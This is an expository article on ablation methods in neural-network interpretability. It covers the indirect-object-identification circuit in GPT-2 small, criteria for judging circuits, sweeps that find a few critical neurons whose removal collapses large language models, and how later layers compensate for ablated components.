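# Ablating neural network components: effects outside the identified circuit

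## Circuits, ablation and what counts as a non-local effect

Researchers use ablation to study trained neural networks by removing parts of them. While the network runs, an experimenter replaces the output of one part with a value that carries no information about the input, then checks how the network's behavior changes. The procedure resembles lesion studies in neuroscience and gene knockouts in genetics, and many interpretability researchers call it a knockout.

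Ablation is among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines this field as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms people can understand. A typical explanation names a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that the researchers claim produces one behaviour. A component is any part that an experimenter can ablate separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a single connection. Everything outside the circuit is its complement.

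If a circuit correctly explains a behaviour, removing parts of the circuit should damage the behaviour, and removing the rest of the network should leave it intact. This reasoning assumes that an ablation affects only the components and behaviours that the circuit account links to the removed part. Often an ablation also changes other components or behaviours, and these changes are called non-local effects.

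### The transformer as a sum

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and, at every position, computes a score for each token that might come next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a form that suits ablation. For each token position the model holds a vector called the residual stream, which has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The stream begins as an embedding of the token. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. The stream itself does no processing, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added.

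Two kinds of block add to the stream at each position. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, the ordinary layers of neurons) work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" vector from the current position with "key" vectors from that position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average "value" vectors from the same positions, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the current position's stream. The head is said to "attend" to the positions with high weights. Standard code stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own matrix and summing the outputs, so ablating a head replaces one term in that sum.

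After the last layer the model normalises the stream, subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by a measure of their spread. It multiplies the result by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If one sets the normalisation aside, the logit of a token *t* is

logit(*t*) = *u*ₜ · *x*₀ + Σ *u*ₜ · *h*ᵢ + Σ *u*ₜ · *m*ⱼ

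where *u*ₜ is the token's unembedding vector, *x*₀ the embedding at the final position, *h*ᵢ the outputs of the heads and *m*ⱼ the outputs of the MLP blocks. Every component has its own share in every logit, and a researcher can calculate that share without removing anything. The normalisation spoils the picture a little. Its divisor depends on the whole stream, so taking out one component rescales the shares of all the others.

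Most of the experiments below measure a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. A difference of *d* means the right answer is *e*^*d* times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit difference to probability because components add to logits, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The measure also cancels out components that raise both logits equally. However, it does not capture changes to the logits of other tokens, and it can increase because the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit does not rise.

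### What replaces the missing part

An experimenter who removes a component has to put something in its place, and the choice affects what the experiment tests.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the missing component's average output as a constant offset, in which case the damage reflects the loss of that offset as well as the loss of information. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. If the next word is a name in every reference sentence, a mean-ablated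 head can still signal that a name comes next, but not which one.

The choice of reference inputs therefore determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" tests which components carry the identity of the landmark. Inserting activations from an Italian version of the prompt tests which components carry the language, and may leave the recall of the fact intact. They also distinguish "noising" from "denoising". Noising, or resample ablation, inserts activations from an altered input into a normal run to see which replacements break the answer. Denoising inserts normal activations into the altered run to see which ones restore it. Both are forms of activation patching.

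Experimenters can also choose how much of the network receives the altered output. Ablating a node changes a component's output for everything downstream. Miller and colleagues note that this affects many causal pathways and may have unintended side effects. Ablating an edge changes only what one later component receives from an earlier one, and the rest of the network still gets the earlier component's original output. Ablating whole paths from input to output is more precise still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

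### Direct, indirect and total effect

Suppose a model gives the right answer a logit of 10.0, and one component directly contributes 2.0 of that. If an experimenter removes the component and holds all others at their original outputs, the logit falls to 8.0. This loss of 2.0 is the component's direct effect.

The experimenter then removes the component again and lets the later ones recompute. Because the residual stream they receive has changed, they add 1.7 more to the logit than before, and it ends at 9.7. The total effect, which includes these downstream changes, is a drop of only 0.3. The difference between this and the direct effect of 2.0 is the indirect effect, the part that passes through other components, which here offsets 1.7 of the drop.

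Indirect effects are often ordinary. For example, an early head may contribute nothing directly to the logits but have a large total effect because a later head needs its output to find the right word. In self-repair, however, the indirect effect opposes the direct effect. Later components offset the damage from the ablation, so an important component appears to do almost nothing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that direct and total effects, two natural measures of a component's importance, correlate much less in language models than expected.

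### The running example: indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In this task, the model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three positions in the sentence matter below: the indirect object ("Mary"), the first mention of the subject ("John") and its second mention.

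They generated sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects, and varied which name came first. Over 100,000 examples, the mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object. The model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of examples, though the indirect object's average probability was 49%. The task is still used to benchmark this model, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy in its own run.

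For their ablations, Wang and colleagues used mean values from a second set of sentences, built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name is repeated and none is the natural answer. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs to predict the right name.

They found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a form of edge ablation that they named path patching. To test whether head A affects a later target directly, the procedure runs the model on a normal sentence with all heads frozen at their normal outputs, except that A's output comes from the three-name sentence. It records what the target would then receive, and in a final run changes only that. A large fall in the logit difference means that the direct route from A to the target carries something the task needs. (The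 MLP blocks recompute along the way, so "direct" here means "not through another attention head", a looser sense than in the arithmetic above.)

With the logits as the target, three heads in the late layers stood out as helpful and two as harmful. The researchers then targeted the queries of the three helpful heads and found four earlier heads that influence them. Targeting the values of those four led to still earlier heads. The search identified 26 heads in seven classes. A head's label usually gives its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero.

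| Class | Heads | Attends to | Role in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the preceding token | copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | first "John", from the second | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the token after the first "John", from the second "John" | produce the same signal by another route |
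| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | second "John", from the last token | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary", from the last token | raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | names, from the last token | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | mixed | supply the name once the name movers are gone |

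Together these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues also tested the heads' individual roles by methods other than ablation. For the name movers, they passed a name's vector through each head's value and output matrices. The same name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they swapped in outputs from sentences with different names or a different name order, and found that the position of the first "John" affects the name movers more than the name itself does.

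The negative name movers pass the same copying test with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model make less confident predictions, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. Removing them improves the logit difference, which makes circuits hard to evaluate. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a proposed circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the full performance.

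Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident, while checking that they had not missed any copies of the name movers. They knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the damaged model and found heads that now affected the output directly. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. In the intact model, only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. Of the others, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the subject, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

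Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit covers only attention heads. They did not ablate the MLP blocks when they tested the circuit, so the circuit's "complement" in their experiments consisted of the other heads, and all 12 MLP blocks kept running.

### When a circuit counts as correct

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria, which later work has largely adopted. In their definitions, *M* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and *F* is the average logit difference when only the specified components are left running and the rest are replaced by their means. A backslash means "without".

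A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the model on its own, so that |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. For the IOI circuit this gap is 0.46, meaning the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues express faithfulness as a percentage, dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's.

A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which suffices for the task. A circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful, even though the model uses both. The completeness criterion is meant to detect such omissions. It requires the circuit *C* and the model *M* to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both: for every subset *K* of the circuit, |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small. In this example, if *K* is the one sub-circuit in *C*, removing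 it leaves nothing in the circuit but leaves the other sub-circuit working in the model, so the difference is large. Even if one counts only whole heads, 26 of them have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. A search for subsets with large differences did find some.

Minimality is meant to exclude unnecessary components from the circuit. For each component *v* of the circuit, there should be some set *K* of other circuit components such that removing *v* makes a clear difference once *K* is gone. *K* is removed first because components can be redundant. In the model with twin sub-circuits, for example, removing part of one twin changes nothing until the other is gone.

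Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, relate these criteria to the older ones of necessity and sufficiency. A circuit is necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it to some minimal network, which may be empty, produces the behaviour. A circuit that duplicates work done elsewhere is sufficient but not necessary, while one that performs a single indispensable step is necessary but not sufficient. Completeness would guarantee both properties, but testing it fully is usually infeasible, so Chang and Bergen suggest using the weaker criteria of necessity and sufficiency instead.

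### Three kinds of non-local effect

Whether an effect counts as non-local depends on the account of the circuit. If someone ablates the S-inhibition heads and the name movers then attend to "John", the change appears in components that were not ablated, but the circuit account predicts it, so it does not count as non-local. Non-local effects take three forms, which require different measurements.

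Other components may compensate for an ablated one. The standard example is the backup name movers, which contribute little in the intact model and more once the name movers are removed. Researchers can detect compensation by comparing direct with total effects, or by examining what the remaining components do after the ablation. Wang and colleagues responded by adding the backup heads to the circuit. Their account now includes this compensation, but it does not cover how the remaining heads would respond to other removals.

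Components outside a circuit may matter to the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain. To test for this, experimenters ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Ablating components one at a time can miss such a dependence. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well after they knocked out any single MLP block other than the first, but could not do it at all after they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first together.

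Finally, ablation may change behaviours unrelated to the circuit. An experiment that records only the logits of "Mary" and "John" cannot detect this. Such changes are likely with the IOI circuit because some of its heads have other uses. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are among the five in the model that most strongly show the induction pattern on random repeated sequences, so removing them to disable IOI would probably also impair the continuation of repeated text. Single neurons also often respond to several unrelated concepts, partly because models seem to store more features than they have neurons.

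### The knockout inference

In most uses of ablation, researchers infer what a component does from the effect of removing it. They conclude that it performs a task if removing it hurts performance on that task, and that it is idle if removing it has no effect.

Neither inference is valid as it stands. The positive form is weak because ablating many different components hurts performance. Knocking out the first MLP block ruins indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, but that block is hardly specialised for indirect objects. Chang and Bergen searched GPT-2 models and Pythia models (a family of openly released research models) for the smallest set of parameters that predicts the next token from the current one alone. They found that this set was concentrated in the first MLP layer, and when they ablated it, the models produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token.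 We therefore learn little about IOI from the damage caused by removing such a part. Zero ablation can also mislead because it can break a later component by removing a constant that the component relied on.

A null ablation result does not show that a component is unused if another component can take its place. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with three components, A, B and C, of which only C feeds the output. If C needs both A and B, ablating either one breaks the behaviour, so ablation finds the whole circuit. If C needs only one of them, ablating A or B alone has no effect, and an experimenter who removes one component at a time concludes that both are idle. Denoising finds A and B in the second case but misses them in the first. The name movers in a real model come close to the second case. Ablating all three of these heads, which demonstrably copy the answer to the output, reduces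 the model's logit difference by 5%.

Textbooks and guides tend to recommend testing a circuit with several interventions and checking that the results agree. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples that were not used in the search. The problems that can still arise, according to the same text, include internal states unlike any the model normally enters and several circuits that implement the same behaviour.

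## Removing one component at a time across the whole model

In a sweep, researchers ablate a network's components one at a time and rank them by how much damage each removal causes. They don't need to start from a known circuit, so they can find dependencies on components that no circuit account includes. Most removals have little effect, but a few ruin the model's performance on every task.

### Early sweeps

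The first well-known sweeps used image classifiers. In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted single layers from trained residual networks, whose layers add their outputs to a running sum as transformer blocks do. Deleting almost any one layer barely changed the error rate. Deleting a layer from VGG, an older design in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, reduced accuracy to chance. They attributed the difference to the many paths through a residual network. A signal can pass through or skip each of *n* layers, which gives 2ⁿ paths from input to output, and deleting one layer leaves half of them intact.

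In 2018, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues removed individual units from networks trained on correct labels and from networks trained on random labels, which a network can only memorise. As they removed more units, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy sooner. Removing units that responded mainly to one class of image did no more damage than removing other units. In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig removed one attention head at a time from trained transformers and found no clear loss of performance for most heads.

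These experiments scored networks on whole test sets, where removing a component without lowering the score suggests that the network has spare capacity. Later sweeps use narrower tasks and finer measures. Researchers now treat a harmless removal as ambiguous, because other components may compensate for the missing one. They have also found components whose removal does serious damage.

### A handful of neurons that every output depends on

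In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 openly released language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for the smallest set of neurons whose removal wrecks the model. They measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

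Testing every subset of neurons in a large model is infeasible, so the search has two stages. Qin and colleagues first feed the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and add random noise to the token embeddings. They record how much each neuron's activation changes, average this over 100 noisy copies, and rank the neurons by this average. Then they set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on until perplexity has risen tenfold. The table gives the results for seven of the models on Wikipedia text.

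| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.18 | 1.76 × 10⁶ |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-Instruct | 13 | 8.24 | 9.51 × 10⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 2.24 × 10⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 2.21 × 10⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 4 | 7.69 | 2.39 × 10³ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 1.01 × 10² |

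The abstract attributes a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model. That figure is for Gemma-7B, whose perplexity after masking is far higher than uniform guessing over its vocabulary would give. The 72-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose by a factor of about 2,200, still enough to make its output meaningless. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct hardly fits the pattern. It took masking 45 neurons to reach a perplexity of 101, and the search found no set of up to 1,000 neurons that raised perplexity a hundredfold.

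After masking, three models of about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. One benchmark offers four answers per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. The zeros therefore reflect a failure to produce any answer in the required form. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for instance, answered every question with a row of backslashes. We can't tell from these scores whether any part of the model still works out the right answer.

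The critical neurons do not depend on the test passage, provided it has at least ten tokens. For one model, 16 passages in five languages led to the same three neurons. The neurons also remain critical after further training. Removing the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from the base models Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 raises perplexity from about 4 to more than 20 million.

As a control, Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in the three large models, averaging over ten draws, and saw only a gradual rise in perplexity. Ranking neurons by the size of their activations or gradients also failed to find sets that small. They also made random draws in three small models. In one of these, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, masking 1,000 random neurons in one part of the MLP blocks raised perplexity from 17.9 to 113 on average, with a standard deviation of 191 over 100 draws.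 A spread that wide suggests that most draws did little harm and a few included vital neurons. Qin and colleagues describe the draws in the large models only as random, not as matched to the layers and matrices that contain the critical neurons. The control therefore shows that the critical neurons are unusual within the whole model, but they could be less unusual among neurons in the same layers and matrices.

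Masking one neuron at a time would have missed these sets of critical neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the set has four neurons. Masking any one of them left perplexity at 18.5 or below, and masking any three left it below 25, but masking all four raised it to 1.6 million.

### What counts as a neuron

In the models that Qin and colleagues tested, an MLP block uses three linear maps. The gate and up projections each expand the residual stream into a wider vector. The block applies a non-linear function to the gate vector, then multiplies the result by the up vector entry by entry to get the hidden units' values. The down projection maps the hidden units back to the width of the stream. Nearly all the critical neurons lie in down projections, mostly in the first and last few layers.

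Qin and colleagues put the total number of neurons in Qwen2.5-72B at over 1.1 billion but do not derive the number. Interpretability researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for a hidden unit, and the model has about 2.4 million of those, with 29,568 in each of its 80 layers. Counting every output of every linear map in its attention and MLP blocks gives only about 7 million. A count of parameters does not fit either. In slides for a conference talk on the same work, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the masked fraction of roughly 10⁻⁸ as a share of total parameters, but three out of 72 billion is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

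Their formula identifies a neuron by its layer and index and sets its activation to zero. For a down projection, this most plausibly means one entry of the vector that the MLP block adds to the residual stream. Each entry sums contributions from every hidden unit in the layer, so masking it differs from ablating a hidden unit, which may write to many entries at once. Three masked entries are still a tiny share of the about 655,000 down-projection outputs in the 72-billion-parameter model.

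In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models that describe images by passing the output of a vision encoder to a language model of about 7 billion parameters. They count 11,008 neurons per layer in the gate projection and 4,096 (the width of the residual stream) in the down projection.

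The researchers ranked neurons by activation size, and for InstructBLIP also by the gradient of the loss. They then masked neurons from the top of the list until perplexity jumped at least tenfold in a single step and an automatic score showed that the text no longer matched the image. LLaVA collapsed after they masked four down-projection outputs, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32. On pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to about 14,400. Masking the same four neurons caused a collapse for all ten kinds of object, as did masking a set of five in the gate projection. The model also collapsed on text-only inputs.

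By contrast, Lu and colleagues had to mask 17 to 30% of LLaVA's vision encoder before the model's descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and even then perplexity rose no more than about fivefold. They also report that masking equal numbers of random neurons in the language model had a negligible effect, but give no figures for this control.

InstructBLIP appeared much more robust, collapsing only after 1,000 to 14,400 down-projection neurons were removed, depending on the object. This comparison is weak because only InstructBLIP's neurons were ranked using gradients, and Qin and colleagues had found that gradient rankings miss critical neurons in large language models. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the smallest possible set, so InstructBLIP may have a small critical set that their search did not find.

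### Why the damage spreads

Masking a few numbers in layer 1 can change what every later layer does. Research on unusually large activations suggests how this happens.

The process starts in an early MLP block. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes "super neurons", hidden units with exceptionally large incoming weights. One of them, unit 7890, responds strongly to the first token of a text and hardly at all to later tokens. Most of its outgoing weights are near zero, but a few are large, so it adds enormous values, called massive activations, to a few dimensions of the residual stream, such as dimension 2533.

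A single entry of the down-projection matrix links one hidden unit to one dimension of the stream. Yu and colleagues reported in 2025 that zeroing one such entry can wreck a model, and they named these entries super weights. An experimenter can therefore cut the same signal at the super weight, the super neuron or the masked output. This may be why Lu and colleagues could cause collapse from either the gate projection or the down projection.

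Because each block adds to the stream, the large value stays there unless a later block cancels it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. Later blocks encounter them through normalisation. Each attention or MLP block normalises the stream before reading it, and most current models do so by dividing by the root mean square of the entries:

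RMS(*x*) = √((*x*₁² + … + *x*_d²) / *d*)

Suppose the stream has 4,096 entries, all of size 1 except for one of size 1,000. The root mean square is then about 15.7. Normalisation shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.06 and the large one to 64, so the block receives nearly the same vector whatever the ordinary entries contain. If an experimenter removes the large entry, the root mean square falls to 1 and every other entry reaches the block about 16 times larger than before. This change affects every later block that reads this position.

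Attention then carries the change to other positions. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token holds useful information. In trained models, many heads put most of their weight on a few uninformative tokens, typically the first, called attention sinks. The massive activation gives the first token a nearly constant key vector that heads can learn to match. Removing the activation changes this key, and weight can move from the sink to ordinary tokens. The heads then copy content into the residual stream that they would normally leave out, at many positions and in many layers.

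This account fits a test by Qin and colleagues, who scaled the values of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Perplexity was 5.5 in the intact model, 6.1 with the neurons at half their normal size, about 2,200 at 30%, and 3.9 million at zero. Reversing their sign at full size raised perplexity only to 25.8. Squares do not depend on sign, so the reversal leaves the root mean square roughly unchanged. If the neurons mattered for specific information about the text, reversing them should do at least as much harm as removing them.

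Qin and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which the down projection is a bottleneck and losing the critical neurons destroys meaning that passes through it. They report that masking changed the normalisation values by exactly zero in every layer. That is hard to reconcile with such a large change in the output, unless they recorded something that masking cannot alter, such as the normalisation's learned weights or the size of its output. They also removed the normalisation from one layer at a time in a 16-layer model and found that masking still caused collapse. But the other layers still normalised the stream in each run, so the test doesn't rule out the account above. They also suggest a link to attention sinks, which they leave for future work.

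The role of the critical neurons in the last layers is less clear. They may cancel the massive activations before the final normalisation, but neither study tests this.

If the account is right, the early critical neurons contain little or no knowledge of language and instead supply an almost constant value that the rest of the network learned to depend on during training. Zero ablation removes that value, while mean ablation at the same token position would keep most of it. Comparing the two would show how much of the collapse comes from losing the constant and how much from losing information.

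The effect also varies between models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the zeroing test on ten models and confirmed that super weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two fully open models. It found that large weights are not critical in every model family, and concluded that identifying a super weight requires checking whether the weight produces an outlier activation, not just how large it is.

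### Every head in GPT-2 small

Sweeps over attention heads give less dramatic results that are easier to misread. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) zero-ablated each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task, a simple test of induction (continuing a repeated sequence). Each prompt contains four common words in random order, a full stop, and the first three words again. The correct continuation is the fourth word. Huang used 100 examples to select the heads with the largest effects and another 100 to measure those effects.

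The study began with a programming error that Huang found in existing code. To remove one head, an experimenter must zero its slice of the stacked head results before the output matrix mixes them. The faulty code zeroed a slice of the same size after the mixing, which deletes part of every head's contribution. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (*r* = 0.057), and the two methods' top-five lists shared no heads. The faulty code runs without raising an error and produces a plausible ranking, so a researcher could easily publish the incorrect results.

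Accuracy can also hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing any answer. On a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, the model scored 0%, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall on both tasks. This log-probability averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on addition.

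With the correct method, heads 0.0, 0.7, 1.3, 11.0 and 0.10 had the five largest effects. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats (natural-log units) on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029 nats, and with another 1,000 sets that excluded the original five but had the same number of heads from each layer, whose average effect was 0.051 nats. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an average effect as the selected heads, giving *p* = 0.001 in each comparison, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow.

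These controls rule out chance in the selection of examples, and the second also rules out the possibility that removing any head in the same layers would do as much damage. But they are not especially demanding, because the ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical on the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). With a ranking that stable, removing the top five heads is bound to do more damage than removing nearly any random five.

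The controls do not show that Huang's five heads perform induction, and Huang does not claim that they do. The task calls for induction, but the five include none of Wang and colleagues' four induction heads, which are all in layers 5 and 6. Those heads may rank lower because they share the work, so each can make up for the loss of another, but Huang reports only the top five. Of these, only head 0.10 appears in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, as a duplicate token head, and detecting repeated words would also help with copying. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where a head can influence almost everything that follows.

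To check whether the effect was specific to copying, Huang subtracted the damage that the same five ablations did to addition from the damage they did to copying. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats, two thirds as much as on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, and random sets gave a difference at least as large in about 8% of draws (*p* = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, removing the heads again hurt copying more than both controls did, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (*p* = 0.274). The sweep therefore found heads in GPT-2 small whose removal reliably hurts copying, but no good evidence that it hurts copying more than addition.

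Addition is an awkward comparison because GPT-2 small can't add. A lower log-probability for an answer the model wouldn't have given anyway may reflect a general disturbance of its predictions more than damage to arithmetic. A second task that the model performs well would be a better test. Huang also used only zero ablation, so part of the damage could come from removing a component's average output.

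The specificity test did succeed on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability on copying by 0.586 nats, compared with 0.080 for random heads, and the difference between the effects on copying and addition was 0.492 nats (*p* = 0.001). The failure on GPT-2 small is therefore specific to that model and task, and the same procedure may find heads with narrower effects elsewhere.

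### Neurons with narrow roles

The most local single-neuron roles so far come from a model trained only on Sudoku. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions, and it correctly completed 97.5% of 150,000 unseen grids. In its final MLP layer, they identified neurons that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left and then raise the logit for placing that digit there. If this account is right, ablating such a neuron should weaken one placement without affecting those in other cells.

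Such a local effect is likely for two reasons. First, the model's vocabulary has a separate token for each of the 729 combinations of cell and digit, and its final layer has 3,456 hidden units, enough for several per combination. Second, no attention head or MLP block comes after these neurons, so only the final normalisation can pass the effect of removing them on to other logits. By contrast, the early critical neurons of a language model come before nearly every other component.

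Ablating a neuron with a narrow role may still not change the model's answer. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the residual stream already strongly favours the correct digit before the final MLP layer, which amplifies that preference. Ablating one of these neurons could therefore lower the correct digit's logit but leave it the highest, and a sweep that counted only wrong answers might miss the effect.

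## How the rest of the network responds to an ablation

An ablation sweep can't distinguish an idle component from one whose loss later components compensate for. To tell them apart, researchers ablate one component and measure what each later one contributes. Studies since 2023 have consistently found that later components often offset some of the loss, but they explain it differently, and some argue that "repair" is the wrong word for it.

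### Measuring every later layer

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model built to the same design as the lab's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts that each stop just before a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

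They first ran the model normally and calculated the direct effect of each attention layer (all the heads of one layer together) and each MLP block. To do this they multiplied each output by the unembedding matrix and kept the final normalisation's divisor at its normal value. They then resample-ablated one layer, let the later layers recompute, and calculated the direct effects again. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they used 15 alternative prompts. Finally, they subtracted the old direct effects from the new ones and added up the differences. For an ablation of attention layer *k*, this sum is the compensatory effect:

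CE(*k*) = Σ ΔDE(*a*ₗ) + Σ ΔDE(*m*ₗ)

Here *a*ₗ is attention layer *l*, *m*ₗ is the MLP block of layer *l*, and ΔDE is the direct effect after the ablation minus the direct effect before it. The first sum runs over the attention layers after *k*. The second starts at layer *k*, because each layer's MLP block comes after its attention.

McGrath and colleagues found that, on most prompts and in most layers, removing a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect a drop at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers lose the removed layer's output too. When a middle layer was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

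The size of the response depends on depth. Early layers have almost no direct effect, although ablating them does great damage, and the last layers have little after them that could respond. In the layers between, the compensatory effect rises with the direct effect of the ablated layer. At layer 23, a linear fit between the two across prompts explains 92% of the variance. For every layer past 13, the slope of such a fit is below one, so compensation is partial on average.

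The response also seemed confined to a few places. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, ablating an earlier attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many later MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. If this holds generally, an ablation's non-local effects are easier to trace than you would expect from the number of later layers.

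However, McGrath and colleagues call the evidence from these examples largely anecdotal. Their measure also records only what each layer adds to one logit at the last position, so it could miss many other changes in a layer's output. For example, layer 20 might also supply features that the ablated layer would have passed to later layers, a possibility they raise but do not test.

### Erasure and self-repair

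McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that a harmless ablation can have two different explanations. An input *u* sets a component's output *x* to *u*, and a later component adds its own response *f*:

*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

An experimenter sets *x* to zero. Two choices of *f* leave *y* unchanged:

- Erasure: *f* = −*x*. The later component cancels whatever *x* adds, so *y* is zero with or without the ablation.
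- Self-repair: *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise. The later component does nothing until *x* goes missing and then supplies the same value, so *y* is always *u*.

The total effect of ablating *x* is zero under both erasure and self-repair. Under erasure, this is because *x* never affected the output, whereas under self-repair the output depends on the value that *x* carries, but a second component can provide it.

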